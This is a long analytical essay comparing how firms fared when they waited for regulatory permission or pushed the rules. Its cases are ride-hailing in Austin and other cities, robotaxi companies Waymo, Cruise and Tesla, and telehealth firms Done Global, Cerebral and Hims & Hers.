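In Austin, the firms that waited for permission gained only some of Uber and Lyft's customers after the two companies left. The Texas Tribune's *Ride-hailing nonprofit struggles to survive in Austin* (2017) describes a university survey of people who had used the two big apps. Only 40% switched to another ride-hailing company, while the other 60% made similar trips some other way, such as walking or driving themselves. Among those who switched, about half mostly used RideAustin, a third used Fasten and a tenth used Fare.

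On May 29, 2017, the governor signed a state law that overrode Austin's rule, and Uber and Lyft returned the same day. RideAustin's weekly rides fell from 59,000 just before their return to 22,000 about two weeks later. Fare closed within a week of the return, telling customers that it could not "endure the recent loss of business". RideAustin cut its staff from 25 to 12, lowered its fares and gave up its headquarters.

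Some of the drop would have happened anyway. University of Texas students leave for the summer, and RideAustin's chief executive, Andy Tryba, blamed part of the loss on that. RideAustin had opened the previous June, so it had no earlier spring for comparison. Fasten is a rough comparison, because the students' departure should have hurt both apps. Fasten claimed to have lost only about 16% of its trips. If that was true, and its discounts had not hidden a larger loss, the summer explains only a small part of RideAustin's 63% fall. The Austin Startups writer doubted Fasten's figure. But a seasonal lull would not normally close a company in seven days, as happened to Fare.

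Price is a less convincing explanation. RideAustin's managers thought that the most price-sensitive riders had left first, and they cut fares to match Uber and Lyft. But the Austin Startups writer compared the apps on busy nights and did not find Uber and Lyft cheaper. Late on the first Friday after the two companies returned, Fasten was charging at most 1.4 times its normal fare downtown, while Lyft's surcharge reached 350%, or 4.5 times the normal fare. This evidence is a few screenshots from one critic of RideAustin, but fares that high appear only when many people are requesting rides, so a good number of riders were choosing Lyft while cheaper cars were available.

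Habit and reliability better explain why riders left. The local apps had crashed on important nights, including the busiest night of the South by Southwest festival. RideAustin also lost riders much faster than drivers. Its active drivers fell only 21%, from 2,741 in the week before the return to 2,167 two weeks later, while average weekly rides per driver fell from about 22 to about 10. A shortage of cars therefore did not push riders away. They went back to apps that they already knew and that worked in every other city they visited, and the drivers had good reason to follow.

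Hardly any passengers seem to have stayed with an app because of its fingerprint checks, which they cannot see. This agrees with the home-repair study by Farronato and colleagues. The referendum had suggested that passengers valued the checks, but the people who voted to keep the rule made up less than a tenth of the city's registered voters, and many of them may never have used the apps.

The Austin case shows how long a compliant firm kept a position that depended on a local rule, but it doesn't compare a firm that complied early with an otherwise equal firm that didn't. Uber and Lyft had built up their Austin customers before they left, and unlike Prosper after its closure, they came back with billions of dollars and an app still on many people's phones. The rule also disappeared on the day they returned, so nobody can separate the effects of the two events.

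Funding also affected how the compliant firms fared against each other. RideAustin had millions in donations, and in the fall of 2016 it cut its fares to 99 cents a mile, less than half what some smaller local companies charged. The Austin Startups writer thinks this fare cut, more than Uber's return, put most of the smaller companies out of business. Tryba hoped RideAustin could keep a niche of 20,000 to 25,000 rides a week. It survived for three more years after Uber returned and closed in 2020, during the pandemic.

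### Which rules were worth avoiding

San Francisco and Austin are only two cities, each with its own politics. Anil and Ellison compared 250 American cities and towns to find out which regulations made a place attractive to Uber. They scored each place's 2015 taxi rules on three scales: safety, such as background checks and the maximum age of cars; operations, such as fixed fares and round-the-clock service; and barriers to entry, such as a requirement to prove that the public needed another taxi company. Uber had entered 161 of the 250 places by the time they collected their data.

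They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely an event is at any moment, given that it has not happened yet. Uber was about three times as likely to enter a city with the highest barriers as an otherwise similar city with the lowest. This difference in barriers had as large an effect on Uber's expected profit as multiplying the city's population by 2.6. Stricter safety rules for taxis made no measurable difference, and the operating rules gave mixed results.

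Anil and Ellison infer profit from the order in which Uber entered cities. Population, wages and public transport explained most of the timing, and the effect of barriers was significant in only some versions of the model. Still, the pattern suggests that Uber gained mainly from avoiding limits on competition and much less from avoiding safety rules.

That seems to conflict with Austin, where Uber left rather than accept a safety rule requiring drivers to be fingerprinted. Fingerprinting may burden ride-hailing firms more than taxi companies. A full-time taxi driver goes through the check once and works for years, so the rule hardly reduces the number of taxis, and a company that avoids it gains little advantage over them. Uber relied on large numbers of people who might drive for only a few weeks, so the same check would have slowed its recruitment far more and weakened its network effect.

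### Which places gave way, and at what price

Between 2009 and 2019, 64 American cities issued 130 bans on ride-hailing. Paik and colleagues studied why some cities banned the apps while others welcomed them. They collected bans from 2011 to 2015 and interviewed city officials and company managers, and one of them signed up as a driver for both Uber and Lyft. They found that mayors with little political competition, such as those who had served several terms, were more likely to ban the apps. They argue that such mayors have closer ties to local taxi firms and less need to please passengers. The link between little political competition and bans was weaker in larger cities and where unemployment was high.

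Long-serving mayors may govern different kinds of cities than newer mayors do, which could explain part of this result. But Uber's arrival cannot have influenced who was in office when the government first responded, because no city in the data held a mayoral election between the two events.

Paik and colleagues also report that when cities ordered the companies out, Lyft often left and Uber often didn't. Uber could afford to appeal in court, which gave it time to become more popular. Lyft, which obeyed more readily, ended up with the smaller market share. That may reflect Uber's money more than its defiance, since a poorer company that ignored the same orders might not have lasted until the appeal.

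State governments eventually mattered more than cities, because a state law could override a local ban. Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, used survival analysis to study how long each state took to legalize ride-hailing after it had started there, often illegally. States that already regulated business more lightly passed their laws sooner. In those states, a company that launches without permission therefore waits less time for legalization, and a competitor that holds back has less time to benefit from any crackdown. Light regulation may not have caused the faster laws, since voters and legislators who prefer it might also have favored Uber for other reasons.

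The companies campaigned to change the law. By 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. It also used its app to urge passengers to write to their legislators. In *By the People and for the People*, Wen, Walker and Yue (2024) tested what these campaigns achieved between 2012 and 2019. For each state and year, they recorded whether the companies had run a petition and whether ride-hailing was legal. Where it was legal, they counted how many of four strict safety rules applied: higher insurance than the industry had agreed to, fingerprint checks, an extra license for drivers, and yearly car inspections by an outside firm.

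| Associated change | Petition campaign by users | More lobbying (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of legalization | More than four times as high | Up by almost half |
| Number of strict safety rules | Over 75% higher | Down by a fifth |

Uber's campaigns and its lobbying were both associated with quicker legalization, but campaigns were also associated with stricter rules and lobbying with milder ones. Like Uber, passengers wanted the service to be legal, but they also wanted to be safe in the car. The link between campaigns and stricter rules appeared only where the app let people edit the message to their legislator, which suggests that some asked for things Uber had not intended. Uber's campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while its lobbying kept growing.

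The companies did not choose states for their campaigns at random. They may have called on their users where they already faced the most opposition, and those states might have written strict rules anyway. To correct for this, Wen and colleagues used protests by Airbnb hosts, which tended to occur in the same states but concerned different bills. The correction is imperfect because a state that is suspicious of one new platform may also be suspicious of others. Wen and colleagues do not claim that the campaigns caused the changes.

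The increase in strictness is also small in absolute terms. By 2019, 49 states had legalized ride-hailing. Ten of them required the higher insurance, five required fingerprints, ten required the extra license and fourteen required outside inspections. That is 39 strict rules, or an average of about 0.8 per state. For a state that would otherwise have had 0.7 of a rule, a 75% increase adds about half a rule.

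A company that had fingerprinted every driver from 2012 would have gone beyond what 44 of the 49 states required seven years later. It would have recruited more slowly, but would have had lower retrofit costs in only five states. These studies do not test whether the extra checks would have prevented assaults on passengers.

### Where the law held

Launching illegally and legalizing later did not always work, even for Uber. According to Mobility Lab, a transport research group, Uber began operating illegally in Portland, Oregon, in 2014, then hired an influential lobbyist and agreed to suspend service for several months while the city wrote new rules. It then returned legally, and the pause seems to have done it little harm. In 2017, though, the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify city regulators, show them cars that did not exist and cancel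 their rides. The news effectively ended a bill that would have legalized ride-hailing across Oregon and overridden Portland's rules.

Outside the United States, resistance to ride-hailing was often firmer. By 2015 France, Germany, Spain, Italy, South Korea and Thailand had banned rides with unlicensed drivers, at least for a time. Flores Dewey and Rayle point to well-organized taxi industries, stronger traditions of regulation and better alternatives to the car in cities such as Paris and Seoul. In California and Texas, companies had also been able to bypass city officials and turn to the state, which taxi owners had less power to influence.

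The Netherlands is the clearest counterexample. Uber launched UberPop, its service with unlicensed drivers, in Amsterdam in July 2014. A Dutch court ruled that December that the service broke the taxi law, but Uber kept running it until November 2015. Operating without permission had won Uber a part in rewriting California's rules, but it kept Uber out of the Dutch talks on new taxi rules that Hughes describes. In 2019, Uber paid €2.3 million to settle the criminal case over UberPop.

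After the failure, Uber lost a product but stayed in the Dutch market with licensed drivers, much as it had begun in 2010. The Netherlands had stopped limiting the number of taxis in 2000, so a driver could get a license at moderate expense. Uber therefore had less to gain from avoiding the law there than in San Francisco, where the cap on permits had left thousands of passengers without a ride.

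## Did the robotaxi firms that proved safety first win?

Waymo, the robotaxi company that tested longest before opening to the public, was well ahead in late 2026. Owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, it gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco before Waymo did. Cruise lost its permits in October 2023 after giving regulators an incomplete account of a crash, and GM later ended the service. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Texas in 2025, under lighter rules than California's, and its results are the hardest to interpret.

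The taxi permits that Uber avoided mostly limited the number of cars. A robotaxi permit depends on evidence that the car drives safely, so it is a closer comparison to safety assurance in AI. Some AI developers also release models in stages, as robotaxi firms do with their cars.

### What California requires

A robotaxi company needs permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and charge them.

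California's DMV grants permission in three steps: testing with a safety driver behind the wheel, testing without one, and deployment, or ordinary commercial use. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) sets out the rules the agency adopted on April 28, 2026. A company must drive 50,000 miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for a heavy truck. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area or speed, a milder option than suspending its permit.

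The CPUC issues its own permits for passenger service (CPUC, *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*). A company with a pilot permit may carry passengers but not charge them, and one with a deployment permit may collect fares. Each permit has separate versions for cars with and without a safety driver. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules leave these requirements in place.

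California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles, and meeting that requirement is weak evidence of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets it serves. At that rate, a car would average 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would average 0.94, so it would still have about a 40% chance of finishing a stage without one. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, cites research finding that proving safety by mileage would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

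The miles are not much of a barrier to newcomers either. Ten cars driving 200 miles a day would finish a stage in 25 days. Waiting for the agencies can take longer. In August 2026 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The DMV had approved the same areas the year before, so Waymo waited at least seven more months for the CPUC's approval.

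### Waymo's slow start

In 2009, Google began the self-driving car project that became Waymo. Waymo started charging a small group of riders in Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers in the cars. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service there to the public. Arizona had no staged permits like California's, so Waymo decided for itself how much testing was enough.

Growth came even later. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. The company gave the public a little over 700,000 driverless rides in 2023, according to Waymo (2023), and more than twice as many in California in September 2026 alone.

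That September figure comes from CPUC data analyzed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It works out to about 357,000 rides a week, up 50% from a year earlier. Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

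Waymo's growth has been uneven. The company halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level. Its cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. In November, San Diego transport officials asked for more local control over driverless cars after a ban on Waymo's use of California freeways and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

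### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

Since 2023 Waymo has published comparisons between its cars and human drivers. It counts its own crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires of driverless car operators. It calculates the human crash rate from police reports and miles driven in the same cities, excluding freeways. It then raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

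The results below cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the approximate counts are calculated from those figures.

| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
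| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only part of the gap. Without it, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

The best outside check on robotaxi companies' own safety results is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The researchers read the written descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and test cars from several companies. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had been an ordinary one. This removed most of the scrapes that only a robotaxi company has to report. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68%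 lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

For injuries, the two studies reach nearly the same answer from very different numbers.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The human crash rate in Waymo's comparison is two and a half times the rate in the IIHS study, which didn't correct for unreported crashes or weight by neighborhood. The IIHS study also counted far fewer Waymo crashes as serious enough to include, so the two studies found similar ratios between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate. Because their methods differ, this agreement is better evidence than either study alone, though both rely on mileage figures that Waymo supplied.

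Quartz (2026) reported analysts' complaint that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The motoring writer Justin Hughes (2026) argued in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the reports was subjective. They also found that about half of Waymo's cars in the driverless crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

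Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but a car with the human rate would also have had about a one-in-three chance of that. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still be less safe than a careful driver.

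### Cruise's crash and the missing part of the story

Cruise followed California's permit process too. On February 28, 2022, the CPUC cleared both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides with a safety driver (CPUC, 2022). In June 2022, Cruise became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, though only at night and in part of the city. Waymo didn't get its driverless fare permit until August 2023, when the CPUC let both companies operate throughout the city at all hours. By then Cruise had also started in Phoenix and Austin and was preparing to open in more cities.

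On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first accounts described the impact but left out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that when staff met the DMV on October 3, they tried to play the full video but never mentioned what happened after the car first stopped. The DMV said it had not seen that part. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger and the company's misrepresentation of the facts.

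Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report. GM had spent more than $10 billion on the business by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi service. As at Zenefits, the company's losses were far larger than its penalties.

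Cruise's driving may also have been worse than Waymo's. The IIHS team judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to tell the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. In 2023 Cruise had 38 such crashes in driverless operation in less than ten months, while Waymo had 16 in the full year. But Cruise released too little mileage data to calculate a comparable rate, and it drove mostly in San Francisco, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than in Phoenix.

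Both companies obtained their permits before charging passengers, and Cruise obtained one before the other company did. Cruise ended because of a crash that another driver started and because regulators could not trust its account of the crash.

### Tesla in Texas and Nevada

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front seat of each, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The observers sat on the passenger side, and in California a car with nobody behind the wheel would have needed a driverless testing permit. Texas required no state permit at the time because a law requiring one, which its legislature had just passed, had not yet taken effect.

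Tesla legally launched its service in a state with easier rules, much as Waymo had when it opened in Arizona first. The companies differed in how much they tested without passengers and in what they published afterward. Tesla used its first paying riders' trips as part of the test, with an observer as a safeguard.

The service has since grown quickly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the number of Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000. It records a petition, opened in October, alleging that the cars speed in school zones. NHTSA had not decided whether to investigate. Federal investigators also opened an inquiry into Waymo in 2026, after one of its cars struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

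Tesla also has permission to grow much further in Nevada. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) announced that the state had approved Tesla for up to 5,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas in its first 12 months, and Waymo for up to 1,000. Waymo's longer safety record did not earn it a larger limit, though the limits may simply reflect what each company asked for.

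Tesla's crash record is too limited to judge. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) puts the purpose-built robotaxi's crashes at eight in the two months after its launch. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (Webtekno, 2026) reports that four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, and that the two that injured people happened in faster runs with a test driver. The count means little without the number of miles driven. Waymo reported 6 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, and at that rate eight collisions would take about 1.3 million miles. The comparison somewhat favors Tesla, because California counts any contact, however minor, while the federal reports now leave out many small ones.

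In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, calculated in November that the company's robotaxi crashes were rising faster than its miles. Motorhead also argued that five interventions by remote operators cast doubt on whether the cars drive themselves. Remote help alone does not settle that question, since Waymo's staff assisted its cars about 162,000 times in California in the third quarter. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who advises the car, from a remote driver, who controls it.

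### Safety work, money or a head start

GM's $10 billion was enough to keep Cruise going for years, so money does not explain why Waymo beat it. But Waymo needed a rich parent company to go slowly. It spent eleven years on development before the public could ride without a driver, and in October 2024 it raised another $5.6 billion in a round that Alphabet led. A startup like Sidecar, which ran out of money within four years, could not have done the same, however careful its founders were.

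The early start mattered too, but in San Francisco Cruise was the first to charge for driverless rides. After October 2023 Waymo had the city's driverless market almost to itself, much as LendingClub had online lending to itself while Prosper was closed. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco grew from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, partly because Cruise had collapsed.

Safety work best explains why Waymo was still operating when that chance came. Teoh and colleagues name two crashes, one involving Cruise and one involving Uber, that each helped shut down a driverless program. Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets in December 2016 without a DMV permit and moved its tests to Arizona after the DMV revoked the cars' registrations. One of its cars killed a pedestrian there in March 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Waymo has had injuries, a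 federal inquiry and a freeway halt, but it kept its permits. Nobody can say how much of that came from better driving, more open reporting or luck.

Tesla's growth from a dozen cars to about 1,000 in 16 months weakens the claim that a firm has to spend a decade proving safety before it can enter. But Tesla entered after Waymo had shown riders that a driverless taxi could work. Its record is also too short to show that it avoided the risk that ended Cruise and Uber's program. If each car drove 100 miles a day, a fleet of 1,000 would need about 15 months to cover the distance that human drivers average per fatal crash.

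## Did telehealth firms that pushed the rules keep their gains?

Three American telehealth companies that pushed the rules had very different outcomes. A judge sentenced the founder of Done Global to six years in prison. Cerebral, which investors had valued at $4.8 billion, could not afford a $2.9 million fine. Hims & Hers kept selling versions of a patented weight-loss drug after the shortage that had justified copying it ended. The drug's maker sued in February 2026, and a month later Hims became an authorized seller of the original. Hims's sales are still growing, but the company now loses money, and by November its shares had fallen about 70% from their peak.

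Unlike robotaxi companies in California, the three telehealth firms didn't need their own permits to open. They recruited licensed doctors, nurses and pharmacies.

### Rules on doctors, stimulants and copied drugs

An American doctor generally needs a license from the state where the patient is, so a national telehealth service needs clinicians licensed in all 50 states. Since 2017 a compact among many states has made it quicker to get several licenses, though each state still issues its own. Many states also forbid ordinary companies to practice medicine or to direct the doctors who do. Telehealth firms usually comply by using two companies. Doctors own the one that treats patients, and investors own the one that supplies software, advertising and administration. This arrangement, like a fintech app's use of a partner bank's license, depends on the license holder really making the decisions.

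Federal law adds limits on controlled drugs, which people may misuse. Adderall, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), is in Schedule II, the strictest class that doctors can normally prescribe. A 2008 law required a clinician to examine a patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs online. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspended that requirement in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and at the start of 2026 it extended the exception to the end of that year. Even without the in-person exam, a prescription still needed a legitimate medical purpose and a practitioner acting in the usual course of professional practice, according to *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

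Compounding means preparing a medicine to suit a particular patient, such as a liquid for a child who cannot swallow pills. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not check compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale, so federal law stops pharmacies from routinely making what are essentially copies of approved drugs. That ban does not apply while the approved drug is on the FDA's shortage list. Even without a shortage, a pharmacy may alter a drug if the prescriber decides the change makes a significant difference for that patient.

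Both exceptions mattered for semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. The FDA put it on the shortage list in 2022 and declared the shortage over in February 2025. Ordinary pharmacies had until April 22 to stop copying it, and large compounding plants had until May 22.

### Done Global

Done Global opened around the start of the pandemic and charged a monthly fee for diagnosing and treating ADHD online. Its executives wanted a valuation of more than $1 billion. The IRS, one of the agencies that investigated the company, says in its announcement *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) that they spent over $40 million on social media advertising.

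Done capped first appointments at half the usual length. Its software then automatically messaged the clinician each month to request a refill. Some clinicians signed a refill every 30 seconds and earned up to $60,000 a month. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and refills continued for people in psychiatric hospitals and for some who had died. David Brody, the clinical president, prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people whose records he had never opened.

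Pharmacies acted against Done well before prosecutors did. In 2022, after press reports about how easily the company supplied Adderall, national chains began refusing Done's prescriptions. Executives assured the chains that the company had strong compliance measures. The founder, Ruthia He, later set up a second practice, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around the refusals. Prosecutors charged her and Brody in June 2024, more than four years after Done's launch.

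The prosecutors' figures changed as the case went on. The figures for the original charges come from Bloomberg Law's *Adderall Telehealth Startup Executives Charged With Fraud by US* (2024) and Telecare Aware's *Chutes & Ladders*, an industry newsletter. The next two rows come from the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of Digital Health Company convicted* (2025) and *Digital health company and medical practice indicted in $100m Adderall distribution scheme* (2025).

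| Stage | Pills | Size of the scheme | Paid by insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives charged, June 2024 | Over 40 million | Over $100 million in revenue | About $14 million |
| Executives convicted, November 2025 | Over 40 million | $100 million | About $14 million |
| Company indicted, December 2025 | Over 40 million | Over $100 million in revenue | Not given |
| Executives sentenced, July 2026 | Over 37 million | $90 million | About $12.3 million |

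Prosecutors did not explain the lower figures when they announced the sentences, and an official quoted in the announcement still cited more than 40 million pills. The figures may have changed because judges consider drug quantities and losses at sentencing, which gives defense lawyers a reason to contest them. On any of these figures, Done spent about two-fifths of its revenue or more on advertising.

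The jury convicted both executives of conspiracy, illegal distribution and health care fraud, and also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. She was sentenced to six years in prison, 18 times the term that Binance's founder served after his plea. Brody was sentenced to two years, and each owes a $1 million fine. On the drug charges, Done could owe up to twice its proceeds, or about $200 million based on the prosecutors' revenue figure. Telecare Aware had found no further news of Done's case by July 2026, and noted that the company also trades as Mindful Health.

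Done is weak evidence about the gray zone because it broke settled law. Prosecutors argued that it had prescribed without real medical judgment, which was already a crime before the pandemic. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that prosecutors never called online prescribing or the pandemic exception unlawful. The exception did let Done grow quickly, because it could not have signed up patients across the country from a website if a clinician had needed to meet each one in person first.

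### Cerebral

Cerebral prescribed the same stimulants under the same exception and was much larger. It began selling online treatment for depression and anxiety in October 2019. Healthcare Dive reports that the company raised hundreds of millions of dollars during the pandemic. In December 2021, investors led by the Japanese firm SoftBank valued it at $4.8 billion.

In an agreement with prosecutors, Cerebral admitted that it had set targets for prescriptions (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). Its chief executive believed that patients who received a drug kept subscribing for longer. In May 2021 he learned that the share of medication patients who got a prescription at their first 30-minute visit had fallen from 95% to 91%. He ordered staff to return it to 95% and called this the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY". Nobody consulted its clinical advisory board. Managers knew of good reasons not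 to prescribe at a first visit, such as a patient who wanted time to think or was seeking drugs to misuse. The rate kept falling, to about 83% by December. In January 2022 Cerebral began offering supervisors bonuses for raising it. Managers also reviewed clinicians who left more than a fifth of new patients without a prescription, but the rate did not improve.

The stimulant target had more effect. Staff calculated that ADHD patients on controlled drugs had 5 to 8% better retention than those on other ADHD medicines. In November 2021, 52.7% of the 2,128 patients with ADHD and no other condition had a stimulant prescription. Cerebral planned to raise this to 70% within two months of starting its campaign, and then to nearly 100%. That winter it emailed more than 500 clinicians, asking them to review over 1,700 patients' files. By its own count, one month of emails led clinicians to prescribe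 stimulants to 240 patients who would not otherwise have received them.

Cerebral was slow to act on signs of misuse. It knew of more than 2,000 duplicate patient addresses on its platform but did not fully deal with them until at least early 2022. At least one patient got stimulants from several of its clinicians after staff had flagged the patient for misusing them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*.

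Cerebral's penalty was mild. It forfeited $3.652 million, which prosecutors estimated it had earned from the increase in ADHD patients on stimulants. They set the fine at the same amount less 20% for cooperation, or $2.922 million, and deferred it for 30 months because Cerebral could not pay. If its finances do not improve, they will waive the fine, and Cerebral will have given up only its estimated gain. In the earlier break-even calculation, a firm facing that penalty would always launch, because even if enforcement were certain, it would be no worse off than if it had complied.

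Cerebral lost far more in other ways. Pharmacies began refusing its stimulant prescriptions in 2022, the board removed the chief executive that May, and the company stopped prescribing controlled drugs in October. In 2024 it also agreed to pay more than $7 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission case over sharing patients' data with advertisers and making subscriptions hard to cancel. The two settlements cost it about $11 million, less than 0.25% of its peak valuation. As at Zenefits, the practices that caused the trouble had earned little. Prosecutors valued the extra stimulant business at under $4 million, though the faster growth may also have helped Cerebral raise money at a high valuation.

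Some of the decline would probably have happened even with better controls, because investors turned away from telehealth generally as the pandemic receded. Cerebral was still in business in July 2026, long after it dropped the product that caused the trouble.

### Hims & Hers and the end of the shortage

Hims opened in 2017 and sold treatments for hair loss and erectile dysfunction online. In May 2024, during a semaglutide shortage, it began offering a compounded version of the drug from $199 a month, when Wegovy's list price was around $1,350. The copying was lawful, though Wegovy's maker, Novo Nordisk, disliked it.

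After the deadlines passed in the spring of 2025, Hims relied on the exception for individual patients to sell "personalized" doses that differed from Novo's standard ones. A doctor can have a good reason to change a dose, for example when a patient cannot tolerate the usual steps. But Hims sold these doses to a mass market, which Novo called illegal. The law was unclear because no court had settled how many personalized prescriptions a company could sell before the exception became a way around the ban.

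Hims escalated in early February 2026 by announcing a compounded semaglutide pill, starting at $49, weeks after Novo had launched its own Wegovy pill. The FDA threatened action, and Hims withdrew the product within two days. Novo sued for patent infringement on February 9. Enforcement had taken about nine months from the end of the shortage grace periods. In March, Novo dropped the suit, and Hims began selling Novo's approved drugs.

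The table shows the company's position at each stage. The sales and subscriber figures in the third row come from Hims & Hers (2025), and those in the fourth row come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hims & Hers Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Semaglutide on sale | Revenue | Subscribers | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | None | $278 million | 1.7 million | About $15 (mid-May) |
| First, 2025 | Copies allowed by the shortage | $586 million | 2.4 million | Above $70 (February peak) |
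| Third, 2025 | Personalized doses | Nearly $600 million | Almost 2.5 million | Mid-$50s (end of September) |
| Third, 2026 | Novo's approved drugs | $890 million | 2.8 million | About $23 (November 9) |

Hims gained most of its new subscribers while copying was legal. It added roughly 700,000 between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, but only about 100,000 over the next six months, when it was selling personalized doses in a legal gray zone. Those doses probably helped it keep the weight-loss patients it already had.

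The latest revenue figures make Hims look stronger than it is. Revenue rose by about $290 million over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but some 60% of the increase came from outside the United States, where Hims had been buying companies. Subscription Insider's *Hims & Hers Raises 2026 Outlook as Subscribers Near 2.9 Million* (2026) notes that one of them, Eucalyptus, had started to add to the totals. American revenue rose 21%. Hims had close to 2.9 million subscribers in the second quarter and 2.79 million in the third, a loss of about 100,000.

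Hims also keeps less of each sale. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the product, fell from 74% to 57% in a year. Of the extra $290 million in sales, only about $65 million remained after those costs. Hims lost $33 million in the quarter, compared with a profit of $15.8 million a year earlier (Gleeson, 2026, *Hims & Hers reports $890.4M Q3 revenue, tightens 2026 outlook*). Without about $39 million in acquisition and restructuring costs, it would have made a profit, but a smaller one than the year before. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the lower margin to the expansion abroad. The switch from cheap copies to drugs that other companies make and price probably contributed too.

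### Firms that moved to approved drugs sooner

Novo had offered Hims much the same deal a year before. In April 2025, as the grace periods were ending, it arranged to sell Wegovy through Hims, Ro and LifeMD, three telehealth companies that had sold compounded semaglutide during the shortage. Ro and LifeMD shifted to the approved drugs and kept their arrangements. Hims went on selling personalized doses alongside Wegovy, and in June Novo ended their partnership and accused Hims of deceptive marketing. Hims' shares fell by about a third that day.

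After its gray-zone year, Hims therefore ended up with an agreement that its two rivals had held throughout. By waiting so long, it gained extra months of high-margin sales and kept patients who stayed because the copies were cheaper, but it lost Wegovy for about eight months and faced a patent suit.

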